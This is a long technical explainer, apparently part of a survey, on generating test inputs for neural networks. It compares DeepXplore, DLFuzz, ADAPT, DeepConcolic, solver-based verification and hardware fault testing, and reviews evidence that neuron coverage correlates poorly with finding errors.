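The loop keeps an input when the networks disagree on it, whether or not unit $n$ became active. It also chooses a new unit at every step, so it rarely tries to activate the same one for long. The last term uses the activation rather than the pre-activation, so an inactive ReLU unit contributes no gradient.

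The constraints keep the input realistic enough for a disagreement between models to count as evidence of an error. For photographs, Pei and colleagues allowed three kinds of change: making the whole image lighter or darker, covering part of it with one rectangle, and adding small black patches that imitate dirt on a lens. For Android apps, the test generator could add entries to the manifest, the file that declares an app's components and permissions, but could not remove any, so the app kept working.

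These constraints are much stricter than the regularisers used for visualisation. The lighting constraint replaces the whole gradient with its average, so the search can only make the input lighter or darker. In the four-unit network, A computes $x_1 - x_2$, and adding the same amount to both inputs leaves that difference unchanged, so changing the lighting cannot activate A if the seed does not already activate it. In a later version of the paper, Pei and colleagues point out that the gradient is hard to compute for many realistic changes, such as adding rain or snow.

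### What DeepXplore found

DeepXplore tested 15 networks that classified digits, photographs, PDF files or Android apps, or steered a car. From 2,000 seeds per network, it produced between 789 and 2,000 inputs on which the networks disagreed. In the best-known example, a driving network correctly turned left on one image but turned right, into a guardrail, on a slightly darker version. On a laptop, DeepXplore took less than a second on average to find a disagreement. Its inputs covered 34.4% more neurons than the same number of random test inputs.

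Pei and colleagues ran the program on digits three times with the activation term ($\lambda_2 = 1$) and three times without it ($\lambda_2 = 0$). Including the term raised coverage by only 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points and reduced the number of disagreements by 10% to 14%. They argue that the remaining inputs were more diverse, but they measured diversity as the average distance between an input and its seed. A hundred near-identical images would score well on that measure if they were all far from their seeds.

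They also report reaching 100% neuron coverage in under a minute on each ImageNet classifier. That figure excludes the fully connected layers, because some of their neurons were very hard to activate. By the count above, those layers contain 62% of VGG-16's neurons.

DeepXplore has a practical drawback: it needs several networks, and they must differ enough to disagree on some inputs. When Pei and colleagues compared two digit classifiers whose training sets differed by a single image, DeepXplore found no disagreement in 1,000 steps. When the training sets differed by 10,000 images, it found one after 257 steps on average.

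### DLFuzz: one network instead of several

Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *DLFuzz*, removed the other networks and compared the tested network with itself. Their program makes a change too small for a person to notice and reports an error if the predicted class changes. Its objective is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} F(x)[c_i] \;-\; F(x)[c] \;+\; \lambda \sum_{n \in S} h_n(x),$$

where $c$ is the class predicted for the seed, $c_1$ to $c_k$ are the next most likely classes (four by default) and $S$ is a set of ten units. If a changed input raises coverage and is still very close to the original, the program also keeps it as a new starting point.

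On six image classifiers, DLFuzz achieved 2.86% higher neuron coverage than DeepXplore on average and changed the images 90% less. It also found 339% more misclassified inputs, but this comparison is uneven because DLFuzz can keep several per seed, while DeepXplore moves on after each success. On the digit classifiers, DeepXplore found 20 such inputs from 20 seeds, the most it can keep in one pass. DLFuzz was also usually faster, except on ResNet-50, where it took 16.7 seconds per misclassified input and DeepXplore took 10.5. Guo, Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the time needed to select units from about 94,000.

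They tried four rules for choosing the ten units: the units that earlier tests had activated most often, the units activated least often, the units with the largest weights, and the units close to the threshold. All four performed similarly, with a slight advantage for the first. That result is strange for a method meant to reach new units, because the first rule picks the units that earlier tests had already reached most often.

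### ADAPT: learning which units to target

Lee, Cha and colleagues (2020) report in *Effective White-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Neuron-Selection Strategy* that no fixed neuron-selection rule works best everywhere. For example, DLFuzz did well on one small network but worse than random selection on ResNet-50 under top-k coverage. Their tool, ADAPT, adjusts its rule as it tests.

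ADAPT describes each unit by 29 yes-or-no features, such as "in the last quarter of the layers" or "never activated". A selection rule gives each feature a weight between −1 and 1, and a unit's score is the sum of the weights of its features. If "never activated" has a weight of 0.8 and "in the second quarter of the layers" has −0.5, a unit with only those two features scores 0.3. ADAPT maximises the activations of the ten highest-scoring units together. It starts with 100 random rules and records which units each rule covers. It then combines the weights of the most successful rules, adds a little random noise and tries the new rules.

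The objective is the sum of the ten units' values, with no term that rewards disagreement or misclassification, so any errors found are by-products of activation maximisation. Lee and colleagues maximise the weighted sum before the non-linear function, so an inactive target can still supply a gradient.

Each tool ran for ten minutes per image on two small digit classifiers and an hour per image on two ImageNet classifiers. On VGG-19, ADAPT reached 67.8% neuron coverage, compared with 49.5% for the next best tool. Gains were smaller on ResNet-50 under top-k coverage, where ADAPT raised the initial 5.6% to 7.8% and no other tool reached 6%. On average across all settings, ADAPT found 4.9 times as many misclassified inputs as the other tools. For DeepXplore, the comparison tested only its unit-selection rule, on a single network with labelled images, so the results are weak evidence about the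 original program, which uses several networks.

The experiment also showed the weakness of targeting frequently activated units. On LeNet-4 with top-k coverage, that version of DLFuzz produced more than 21,000 misclassified images, but they all came from a single seed out of 20 and had the same wrong label. ADAPT produced slightly fewer images, but they came from 16 seeds and covered 48 combinations of seed and wrong label.

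On three of the four networks, ADAPT learned rules that favoured units in the last quarter of the layers. The rules for VGG-19 instead avoided its last layers, which are fully connected. On the small networks, the rules also avoided units that had already been active often, whereas DLFuzz favours such units by default.

Guo, Tao and colleagues describe a 2021 method that addresses realism by adding a term to DeepXplore's objective. The term measures how probable the input is under a generative model. This brings the test input closer to the network's training data, but the tester has to trust the generative model.

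### What each oracle can miss

When two classifiers disagree about a photograph that has one correct label, at least one of them is wrong. DeepXplore's oracle uses this fact, and its main attraction is that no one has to label the photograph. The disagreement doesn't show which classifier is wrong, and if the search has turned the photograph into static, there may be no error. Pei and colleagues sometimes took a majority vote as the correct label, but a majority can be wrong.

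The oracle also misses every mistake that all the networks share. Pei and colleagues consider such mistakes unlikely because developers usually build and train their networks independently. Three networks that each get 5% of inputs wrong will all be wrong on about one input in 8,000 if their errors are independent, but on one in 20 if they always fail on the same inputs. The three networks that classified digits in the experiments had related designs and the same training images, so it is doubtful that their errors were independent. Similarly, classifiers that had all learned about dumbbells from photographs with arms in them would probably all treat the arm as part of the dumbbell.

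DLFuzz's oracle compares predictions before and after a small change to the input, so it misses any error that persists. A network that classifies a clown as a car will pass if it still does so after the change. The oracle can also raise a false alarm if the change alters what the image shows. Guo, Jiang and colleagues checked all 366 of their misclassified inputs by eye and found no such cases.

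Limiting how far an input can move from the original makes the oracle reliable, but it also makes units harder to reach. An inactive unit may need a large change to the input, after which the original label may no longer hold. Lee and colleagues ran into this problem when choosing how many units to maximise at once. They settled on ten, because the input hardly changed with three and often ended up too far from the original with 30.

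Some testers use metamorphic testing, which allows larger changes of a kind that should not affect the answer. Guo, Tao and colleagues list changes in brightness, rotation, blur, fog and rain. For example, a car should steer much the same way in light rain as in dry weather. The oracle then depends on the tester being right about what should stay the same, since a driver should behave differently in heavy fog.

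The remaining option is to compare the network with a copy known to be correct. This gives an exact expected output for any input, including static, but it can only show that the two networks compute the same thing. If the original confuses clowns with cars, a faithful copy will make the same mistake and still pass. Judging a single response is harder still for an agent that acts in a sequence of states, a problem covered in a later section.

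### When the correct output is known

Sometimes the tester wants a faithful copy. A company may sell a trained network as an IP core, a finished component for use in someone else's product, without revealing its weights. The buyer has to check that it works. *On Functional Test Generation for Deep Neural Network IPs* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2019) proposes that the seller supply test inputs, so that the buyer only has to run them and check the outputs.

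The seller knows the weights, so they can use gradients to construct the inputs. Luo and colleagues select some inputs from the training set and generate others with a gradient-based search. They aim to activate as many parameters (weights and biases) as possible and to make any change in a parameter affect the output, which is a stricter requirement than neuron coverage.

In the four-unit network, inputs can reach units without revealing a fault. Let C and D be the network's outputs, and suppose a fault changes the weight from $x_2$ to A from −1 to −2. The inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1) reach every unit that can be reached, but neither reveals the fault. On (1, 0), the network multiplies the faulty weight by zero. On (1, 1), A is inactive with either weight. The input (0.9, 0.1) reveals the fault because C outputs 0.1 instead of 0.2.

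A fault can also change an active unit without affecting the output. If B's bias changes from −1.5 to −1.4, B rises from 0.5 to 0.6 on (1, 1), but C stays at zero because it needs more than 0.6 to activate. No other permitted input reveals this fault either, so it is harmless unless a second fault occurs. A change to −1.3 would be visible because C would output 0.1 on (1, 1).

In symbols, let $y$ be an output and $\theta_i$ a parameter. A small fault that changes the parameter by $\delta$ changes the output by approximately

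$$\delta\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial \theta_i}.$$

A good test input makes this derivative large for many parameters, and a high activation is useful only if it helps achieve that. For the faulty weight into A, the derivative of C equals $x_2$ when A and C are both active. It is 0 on (1, 0) and 0.1 on (0.9, 0.1).

Chip testers have worked this way for decades. *TurboFuzz* (2025), a paper on processor testing, describes the D-Algorithm as one of the earliest systematic methods for finding inputs that activate a fault in a circuit and carry its effect to an observable output. Testers can measure success by fault coverage, the share of listed possible faults that at least one test reveals. To calculate it, they insert the faults one at a time into a simulated copy of the chip and run the tests. *SpikeFI* (2024) provides software to do this for spiking neural networks, whose units communicate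 through brief pulses instead of continuous values.

Much of the recent work on test inputs for neural hardware concerns spiking networks. A spiking network receives its input over time, so a longer test occupies the chip for longer. In *Minimum Time Maximum Fault Coverage Testing of Spiking Neural Networks*, Raptis and Stratigopoulos (2024) generated an input that achieves near-perfect fault coverage and lasts only as long as a few ordinary examples. Compared with earlier methods, theirs cut test generation from days to hours and the test itself from minutes to seconds, which is short enough to repeat the test once a chip is in use. In *Input-Specific and Universal Adversarial Attack Generation for Spiking Neural Networks* (2025), the same researchers constructed inputs that fool a working network. Those inputs have to be subtle, whereas a hardware test input can take any form because its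 correct output is already known.

Existing examples can sometimes serve as test cases, so new inputs need not be generated. *Compact Functional Testing for Neuromorphic Computing Circuits* ranks examples by the margin, in pulses, between the correct circuit's top class and the runner-up. A small fault is most likely to change the answer when this margin is narrow. In two simulated networks, about ten narrow-margin examples gave near-perfect coverage of the faults that affect accuracy, and the researchers also demonstrated the approach on a physical chip. These examples need not activate any unit unusually strongly.

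Comparing only the final class misses smaller faults. If a fault lowers the winning class's score from 0.9 to 0.7 and the runner-up stays at 0.2, the answer is still correct. Comparing the scores would expose the change, provided the reference uses the same arithmetic as the chip. Many chips round weights and activations to 8 bits, so even a fault-free chip's scores may differ slightly from those of the full-precision network. *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (2025) studies one such 8-bit design, in which radiation can flip individual bits, and notes that the spread of faults through this kind of hardware is often poorly understood. Passing a factory test also doesn't rule out a bit flipping later.

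## What if the optimiser cannot activate the neuron?

When a search fails to activate a unit, either it missed an input that works or no permitted input works. Gradient ascent looks the same in both cases. In the four-unit network, a search for C can stop at (1, 1) with a pre-activation of −0.1, and a search for D can stop at (1, 0) with −0.2. A restart could activate C but never D, and neither search shows this. A missed input calls for a better search, whereas a unit that no permitted input can activate should be removed from the coverage count.

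Optimisers commonly miss activating inputs that exist. *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs* (2017) describes a preliminary gradient method that often failed to raise the chosen unit above zero, even in a digit classifier with only 24 hidden units. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest between programs that try to prove properties of networks. One program, SobolBox, samples inputs, improves the best ones by local search and may answer "impossible" when it finds nothing. The organisers counted 55 of its answers as wrong or unsupported, compared with five for the next worst program.

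### Fixing each unit as on or off

An activation pattern is the set of hidden units that are active for a given input. Once the pattern is fixed, each ReLU either passes its pre-activation through or outputs zero, so every activation is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The conditions for each unit to be active or inactive are therefore linear inequalities.

Only A and B feed into D, so four patterns cover every case:

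| A | B | A + B equals | Largest possible value | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | $2x_1 - 1.5$ | 0.5 | (1, 0.75) |
| On | Off | $x_1 - x_2$ | 1 | (1, 0) |
| Off | On | $x_1 + x_2 - 1.5$ | 0.5 | (1, 1) |
| Off | Off | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |

None of these patterns allows A + B to exceed the 1.2 that D needs, so no input can activate D and full coverage is impossible. C needs more than 0.6, which is possible only with A on and B off, so every gradient search that starts with B on gets stuck.

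### Solving for an input within one pattern

A linear program asks for the values that make a linear quantity as large or small as possible while satisfying a set of linear inequalities. Solvers handle such problems efficiently. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*, used them in a tool called DeepConcolic. "Concolic" combines "concrete" and "symbolic": the tool alternates between running the network on actual inputs and solving for new ones. To activate a unit, it works as follows:

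1. Run the existing tests and choose the one that brings an unreached unit closest to activating.
2. Note which units in the earlier layers are on and which are off.
3. Write constraints that keep those units as they are but switch the target on.
4. Solve for the input that satisfies the constraints and is nearest to the existing test.
5. Keep the new input if it is close enough to a correctly labelled example.

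Pre-activations differ in scale between layers, so the first step multiplies each one by a factor for its layer. A value of −2 in a layer whose values go down to −100 can then count as closer to activation than −1 in a layer whose values go down to −10.

Suppose the existing test is (0.7, 0.3) and the target is C. A is 0.4, B is off and C's pre-activation is −0.2. The program is

$$\min \; \max\left(|x_1 - 0.7|,\, |x_2 - 0.3|\right)$$

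$$\text{subject to} \quad x_1 - x_2 \ge 0, \quad x_1 + x_2 \le 1.5, \quad x_1 - x_2 - 0.6 \ge 0.1,$$

with both inputs between 0 and 1. The first two constraints keep A on and B off, and the third switches C on. The solution is (0.85, 0.15), where C is 0.1. Gradient ascent run to the end would have gone on to (1, 0), twice as far from the original test.

The last constraint includes a margin of 0.1 because the nearest solution would otherwise put C at exactly zero, where rounding could determine whether it counted as active. Kaulen and colleagues encountered this problem in 2025, when some inputs violated a property on one computer but not on another.

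Suppose the test set also contains (0.95, 1). C's pre-activation there is −0.15, so this test looks more promising than (0.7, 0.3). But A is off and B is on, and with that pattern C activates only if the two inputs add up to more than 2.1. Their sum cannot exceed 2, so the program has no solution.

The solver's answer is certain only for inputs with that pattern. C can still be activated with A on and B off. In *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018) say that linear programming is guaranteed to find suitable inputs if any exist, but this is true only within the chosen pattern. The DeepConcolic paper acknowledges that other patterns may activate the same unit. When DeepConcolic uses up its budget for a unit, it records a failure, which does not show whether the unit can be activated.

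### What DeepConcolic and the pixel search achieved

DeepConcolic can measure the distance between two images by the largest change to any pixel or by the number of changed pixels, known as the L0 norm. Only the first measure suits linear programming.

The search that DeepConcolic uses for the L0 norm needs no gradients, so a zero gradient cannot stop it. Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2018) developed it in *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* to find the fewest pixels that change a classifier's answer. It tries several values for each pixel in turn, ranks the pixels by their effect and applies the most effective changes together until the answer changes. It then undoes any unnecessary changes. To generate tests for coverage, the researchers changed the goal to activating a chosen unit.

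Both groups compared their neuron coverage with that of DeepXplore. They used classifiers of handwritten digits (MNIST) and of small colour photographs (CIFAR-10):

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepConcolic, linear programming | 97.60% | 84.98% |
| DeepConcolic, L0 norm | 95.91% | 98.63% |
| Ruan and colleagues' own L0 tool | 98.95% | 98.63% |
| DeepXplore, range over three image constraints | 80.77–82.68% | 77.56–83.25% |

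Ruan and colleagues reached over 90% coverage on both datasets by changing no more than three pixels per image. Their digit classifier has four convolutional layers and two fully connected hidden layers of 200 units each. It has 592 neurons if each channel counts as one, or roughly 50,000 or more if every position in a channel counts separately. Their photograph classifier has 896 neurons by the first count and roughly 140,000 by the second.

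These results are weak evidence that solvers beat gradients. DeepXplore finished in seconds, whereas Sun and colleagues allowed up to 12 hours per run. DeepXplore was also limited to realistic changes, while DeepConcolic could change pixels individually. The results do show that many units DeepXplore left inactive could be activated.

Linear programs also become harder to solve as networks grow. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* used them on ten digit classifiers with 152 to 378 hidden units and achieved 87% to 100% coverage on a stricter criterion, which requires pairs of inputs showing that one unit can switch another in the next layer. For networks with millions of units, the same researchers returned to gradient search. According to *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (2021), DeepConcolic is limited to feed-forward classifiers, although the approach could often be extended to networks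 that predict quantities.

### Covering every pattern

To prove that a unit can never activate, a solver has to account for every pattern of active and inactive units before it. With $n$ such units, the number of patterns can be as high as $2^n$, which is about 16.8 million for 24 units and $2 \times 10^{90}$ for 300. Huang, in lecture slides also titled *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, gives more than $2^{10,000}$ as an example and compares each pattern to one path through a program.

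A mixed-integer program can represent all the patterns at once by giving each unit a variable, $z$, that must be 0 or 1. *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) sets out a standard version. Let $g$ be a unit's pre-activation, $h$ its activation and $s$ the amount by which the pre-activation falls below zero. Then

$$g = h - s, \qquad 0 \le h \le Hz, \qquad 0 \le s \le S(1 - z), \qquad z \in \{0, 1\},$$

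where $H$ and $S$ are at least as large as $h$ and $s$ can get. If $z$ is 1, $s$ has to be zero and the activation equals the pre-activation. If $z$ is 0, the activation has to be zero. For B, $H$ can be 0.5 and $S$ can be 1.5. If a solver maximises D's pre-activation under these constraints, it returns −0.2 at (1, 0), together with a guarantee that no permitted input does better.

On the digit classifier with 24 hidden units, the solver took less than a second on each of these problems. Tightening the limits $H$ and $S$ made it more than ten times faster. The inputs it found were provably the best possible but showed no recognisable pattern, so for that network at least, optimised images did not look strange because of a poor search.

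Solvers save time by ruling out many patterns together, a strategy called branch and bound. For D, a rough calculation gives at most 1 for A and 0.5 for B. The sum of 1.5 is above 1.2, so it settles nothing. The solver then splits the problem according to whether B is on:

- **B off:** the sum is at most 1.
- **B on:** the inputs add up to at least 1.5, so $x_2$ is at least 0.5. A is therefore at most 0.5, and the sum is at most 1.

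Both results are below 1.2, which completes the proof without splitting on A. In larger networks, the number of splits can still grow exponentially.

One of the competition's benchmarks shows why no shortcut is likely to work for every network. Its designer turned logic puzzles with up to 100 true-or-false variables into ReLU networks, each of which can output certain values only if its puzzle has a solution. A fast, general method for deciding what a network can output would therefore also solve these puzzles quickly, but they belong to a class of problems (NP-complete) for which nobody knows a fast, general method.

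By 2025, the competition's benchmarks included VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters, but most problems covered only a small region around one input. In one benchmark, each pixel could change by at most 1/255 of its range. Many units stay on or stay off throughout a region this small, which leaves far fewer on/off patterns to check.

Proving that no image can activate a unit requires searching the whole input space, and the benchmarks that covered the whole space had few inputs. One set had networks with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs. Another included networks with up to 67 million parameters and covered a whole square of inputs, but each network had only two inputs and most of its weights were zero. The competition's best-known small problem, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, has 300 hidden units and five inputs. Checking one property originally took from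 seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2025, each program had 116 seconds per property.

Kaulen and colleagues note that the best programs have converged on branch and bound, using graphics processors to calculate the bounds. The winner used mixed-integer programming only for smaller networks.

For an image classifier, a complete proof is therefore realistic mainly for units in early layers. A proof for the first hidden layer needs no solver. If inputs lie between 0 and 1, a unit's highest possible pre-activation is its bias plus the sum of its positive weights. When that total is zero or less, the unit can never activate. Many unreached units deeper in the network will remain unresolved, and a coverage report should list them separately from those proved impossible to activate.

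### Permitted inputs that never occur

A solver applies only the limits that the tester gives it. Suppose the four-unit network's inputs are readings from two thermometers in the same room, which never differ by more than 0.3. The input (1, 0) is within the permitted range and activates C, but it will never occur. If the tester adds the 0.3 limit as a constraint, A can be at most 0.3 when B is off, and the sum is at most 0.5 in the other patterns. C needs more than 0.6, so no real input can activate it, just as none can activate D.

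A proof that no input in the whole numerical range activates the neuron also covers every realistic input, since those all lie within the range. But if a solver finds an activating input, that input may be unrealistic. Adding constraints helps when a few inequalities describe what can occur, as they do for the thermometers. No such list of inequalities exists for photographs, or for most of the states that a game can produce.

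DeepConcolic instead requires each new input to be close to a labelled example. This also gives the tester an expected answer, but it excludes realistic inputs that are unlike any example. A tester can also put a generative model in front of the network and have the solver search over that model's latent vector. One of the 2025 benchmarks does this with a generator that produces road scenes from five numbers. Having so few inputs makes the problem easier, but any proof covers only the images that the generator can produce.

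## Do tests that activate more neurons find more faults?

Testers who try to raise neuron coverage assume that a test set is likely to uncover more errors if it exercises more of a network's behaviour, as Guo and colleagues explain in their survey of 89 papers. A test can't reveal a mistake in the weights leading out of a unit that stays inactive. But 100 images that activate 60% of a network's units will not necessarily reveal more errors than another 100 images that activate 50%.

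Researchers disagree about whether higher coverage means better testing even for ordinary software. *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) treats the link between code coverage and software quality as well established. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020), from the same conference, cites a 2014 study by Inozemtseva and Holmes, which found that code coverage was not strongly correlated with how well a test suite works. Both groups looked for a similar link in neural networks and found little sign of one.

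A tester might use coverage to find errors, to judge whether a test set is thorough enough, or to choose examples for retraining the network. A measure that fails at one of these can still be useful for another.

### Adding coverage to an attack

Harel-Canada and colleagues built coverage into two attacks that generate adversarial examples. Projected gradient descent (PGD) follows the gradient that increases the network's error and keeps every pixel within a fixed distance of its original value. The Carlini–Wagner attack has no fixed limit but penalises large changes. To both, the researchers added a term that favours even activity across a layer. The Carlini–Wagner objective then becomes

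$$\min_{\delta}\; \alpha\,L(x+\delta,\,y) \;+\; \|\delta\|_\infty \;+\; \lambda \sum_{l} D\big(a_l(x+\delta),\,U\big),$$

where $\delta$ is the change to image $x$, $y$ is the correct label, $L$ is low when the network errs, and $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any pixel. The last term compares the activations $a_l$ of each targeted layer with a uniform distribution $U$, in which all units are equally active. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two match.

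When the first-layer activations of the four-unit network are scaled to add up to 1, $D$ is 0.69 on (1, 0), where A is active and B is not. It is 0.06 on (0.9, 0.7), where A is 0.2 and B is 0.1 before scaling. Minimising $D$ therefore tends to switch on inactive units, whereas the DeepDream objective amplifies units that are already active.

Of the eight networks in the experiment, four classify handwritten digits, two classify small colour photographs and two steer a car. Each test suite started as 100 images, split equally among the classes. The researchers produced 2,095 suites by varying $\lambda$ from 0 to 100,000, the targeted layers and the attack strength. Every suite has 100 images, so differences in size cannot explain differences in coverage.

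They then calculated how coverage correlated with three properties of a suite, for each combination of network, attack and threshold. They counted a correlation of 0.7 or more as strong:

| Property of the suite | Strong positive correlations, out of 64 | Negative correlations, out of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of images the network gets wrong | 2 | 33 |
| Naturalness of the images | 1 | 44 |
| Balance of the predicted classes | 3 | 21 |

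The attacks' average success rate fell from 65% without the extra term to 53% with $\lambda = 1$ and 35% with $\lambda = 100{,}000$. A tester who adds the term can expect to find fewer errors. But adding any second goal usually makes an optimiser do worse on its first, so the fall is weak evidence about coverage itself. For thresholds above zero, the average correlations between coverage and errors lie between −0.08 and 0.09. According to the abstract, higher coverage leads to fewer detected defects, but these correlations are more consistent with no dependable relationship.

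The results for naturalness are clearer and suggest that higher coverage goes with less natural images. Harel-Canada and colleagues left the digits out of this analysis and used two standard scores. One, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares the features a large classifier extracts from the altered images and from the originals, and a lower distance means more natural images. In one pair of test suites, the suite with 29% coverage had a distance of 0.10, while the suite with 33% coverage had a distance of 2.96 and visibly noisier images.

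Balance matters because a suite that makes a network predict the same class every time tests little of its output behaviour. The correlations are inconclusive, but a separate experiment gives clearer evidence that raising coverage can reduce balance. The researchers took 300 digits that a network classified correctly, 30 of each, and altered them to raise coverage by about 40%. The network then classified 45% of them as "8". Images of an 8 tend to activate more units than images of other digits, so making other digits look more like an 8 is an easy way to raise coverage.

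They also examined images from DeepXplore and from DeepTest, a similar tool for driving networks. None of the correlations for DeepXplore's images supported the assumption. Many driving scenes had turned completely white but kept their original steering angles as labels, so the tools could count an error where no correct answer existed.

The experiments have two limits. With a threshold of 0.2, the starting images reached 23% of units on average, and the extra term raised that figure by only about a sixth, so it is unclear what happens at much higher coverage. The term also evens out activity within each image, whereas DeepXplore and ADAPT select particular units. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making coverage the objective of test generation, but they do not call it useless.

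### Coverage-guided search against gradient attacks

Yan and colleagues compared PGD with DeepHunter, a tool that changes an image's brightness, blurs it or rotates it, for example, and uses coverage to decide which results to keep. Each method produced 1,000 images for each of eight networks. The table gives the share that the network misclassified:

| Images | Network | DeepHunter | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
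| Handwritten digits | LeNet-1 | 92.5% | 100% |
| Handwritten digits | LeNet-4 | 90.0% | 100% |
| Handwritten digits | LeNet-5 | 84.3% | 100% |
| Small colour photographs | VGG-16 | 94.4% | 88.7% |
| Small colour photographs | ResNet-20 | 94.4% | 99.8% |
| House numbers | SADL-1 | 61.7% | 100% |
| House numbers | SADL-2 | 92.4% | 99.9% |
| House numbers | SADL-3 | 64.4% | 100% |

PGD did better than DeepHunter on every network except VGG-16, and its largest pixel changes were 3 to 100 times smaller. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that comparing pixel changes is a little unfair to DeepHunter, because rotating an image changes many pixels without changing what it shows.

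Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the work on four datasets and nine networks. They added a larger network, a set of higher-resolution images and a second gradient attack that needs less computation. The gradient attacks again uncovered more errors.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of coverage. PGD searches directly for an error, while DeepHunter finds one only by chance, so PGD might well do better even if coverage were a good guide. In another, more informative experiment, Yan and colleagues constrained a gradient attack so that it would barely change coverage. It still succeeded almost every time on all eight networks, so finding these errors evidently does not require activating new units.

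This also weakens an argument for coverage. Ma and colleagues had found that adding adversarial examples to a test set tends to raise coverage, but it does not follow that raising coverage is a good way to find errors.

*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) offers an explanation for the earlier successes. Criteria such as k-multisection coverage divide the space of activations into many small regions. Adversarial examples turn up throughout these regions, while natural examples are sparse. A program that searches for errors will therefore find them almost anywhere, and its success is probably due to the search rather than to high coverage. DeepXplore's results fit this explanation, since it found more disagreements on digits when Pei and colleagues removed its activation term.

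### Coverage and retraining

Yan and colleagues tested whether coverage, even if it is a poor guide to errors, can help pick useful training examples. They added 250 adversarial images at a time to a training set, choosing those that raised coverage most, and retrained the network after each of ten additions. Coverage rose throughout, but the network's resistance to attack went up and down.

They also compared retraining on coverage-guided examples with retraining on PGD examples. On the three house-number networks, coverage-guided retraining raised accuracy on other coverage-guided images by 5 to 7 percentage points but left accuracy under PGD at about 1% or less. PGD retraining raised accuracy under PGD from almost nothing to between 45% and 51%, but lowered accuracy on coverage-guided images by about 5 points.

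Retraining on gradient attacks still failed to repair the errors DeepHunter found when Yang and colleagues limited it to pixel-level changes. DeepHunter's ability to rotate and blur images, while PGD only adjusts pixel values, therefore doesn't fully explain the failure. Coverage-guided tools may find errors that gradient attacks miss, which is the best argument for running both. But coverage guidance may not be the reason, because the same mutations without it might find those errors too.

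Yang and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of coverage by sorting test images into those that had raised it and those that had not. They retrained networks on each group and found no significant difference in quality. Because the same method generated both groups, this is stronger evidence than a comparison of two attacks. At least for retraining, images that reach new units seem to be no more useful than images that don't.

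### How coverage can rise without exposing errors

Coverage often saturates early, though a higher threshold delays this. With the threshold at zero, the 100 starting images in Harel-Canada and colleagues' suites already reached 86% of units on average, and 95% in a 56-layer photograph classifier. When Yan and colleagues added adversarial images ten at a time, five of the six measures they plotted rose quickly and then levelled off. The sixth, the number of top-k patterns, kept rising almost linearly. Adding ordinary images had the same effect, so this measure reflected little more than the number of images.

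Coverage also doesn't measure which combinations of units activate. In the four-unit network, the input (0.9, 0.7) activates both A and B, so this one test covers the whole first layer. But C activates only when A is on and B is off, which this test doesn't try. Harel-Canada and colleagues give the example of a driving network with one unit for vehicles and another for stop signs. A single picture containing both would cover the two units, but the car must also handle a vehicle alone, a stop sign alone and an empty road. Many real units are harder to interpret, and some respond to cats, foxes and cars.

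Finally, unusual inputs can raise coverage without testing anything the network will meet in use. For example, strong activation coverage counts units that exceed their highest activation on the training data. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (Yuan, Pang and Wang, 2021; conference version 2023) measured it on a ResNet classifier of small photographs. The 10,000 ordinary test images left it at zero. A set of 1,000 images altered by the Carlini–Wagner attack raised it to 2.3%, even though the network still classified them as it had before they were altered.

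### Measuring a whole layer at once

Yuan and colleagues respond to saturation and to the neglect of combinations with Neural Coverage, the threshold-free measure mentioned earlier, which treats the layer as the basic element:

$$\mathrm{NLC} = \sum_{l} \frac{1}{m_l^2} \sum_{i=1}^{m_l} \sum_{j=1}^{m_l} \left|\mathrm{cov}(i, j)\right|,$$

where $m_l$ is the number of units in layer $l$ and $\mathrm{cov}(i, j)$ is the covariance of units $i$ and $j$. Covariance is positive when two activations tend to rise together and negative when one tends to rise as the other falls. The covariance of a unit with itself is its variance.

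For the tests (1, 0) and (1, 1), the variances of A and B are 0.25 and 0.0625, and their covariance is −0.125. The first layer therefore scores (0.25 + 0.0625 + 2 × 0.125)/4, or about 0.14. Adding the test (0.9, 0.7) lowers the score to about 0.10. Yuan and colleagues update the score only when it rises, so their program would ignore this test even though it is the first to activate both units.

The measure nevertheless did well as a guide for generating tests. Yuan and colleagues mutated images for two ResNet classifiers, one of small photographs (CIFAR-10) and one trained on ImageNet, and kept the results that raised a given measure. Each run stopped after 10,000 rounds or six hours. The table gives the number of misclassified images out of all the images kept:

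| Guide | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None (random mutation) | 4,730 of 10,000 | 6,448 of 10,000 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,063 of 1,817 | 3,309 of 4,157 |
| Strong activation coverage | 5 of 8 | 8 of 10 |
| Top-k patterns | 5,983 of 9,380 | 7,190 of 10,000 |
| Neural Coverage | 8,716 of 10,000 | 9,975 of 10,000 |

Tests guided by neuron coverage found far fewer errors than random mutation, mainly because so few images raised the coverage. Tests guided by Neural Coverage found the most errors on both datasets. Their images were also closer to the originals than those from random mutation, using the same distance measure as Harel-Canada and colleagues. This partly answers the worry about unnatural inputs.

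All the measures used the same set of mutations, so a stronger attack cannot explain the differences between them. The comparison with random mutation is less controlled, because a guided run could try up to 50 mutations before keeping an image, whereas the random run kept every image it made and did not check how far the image had changed. The experiment also provides little evidence about which units to activate, because Neural Coverage does not select units and the program does not follow their gradients.

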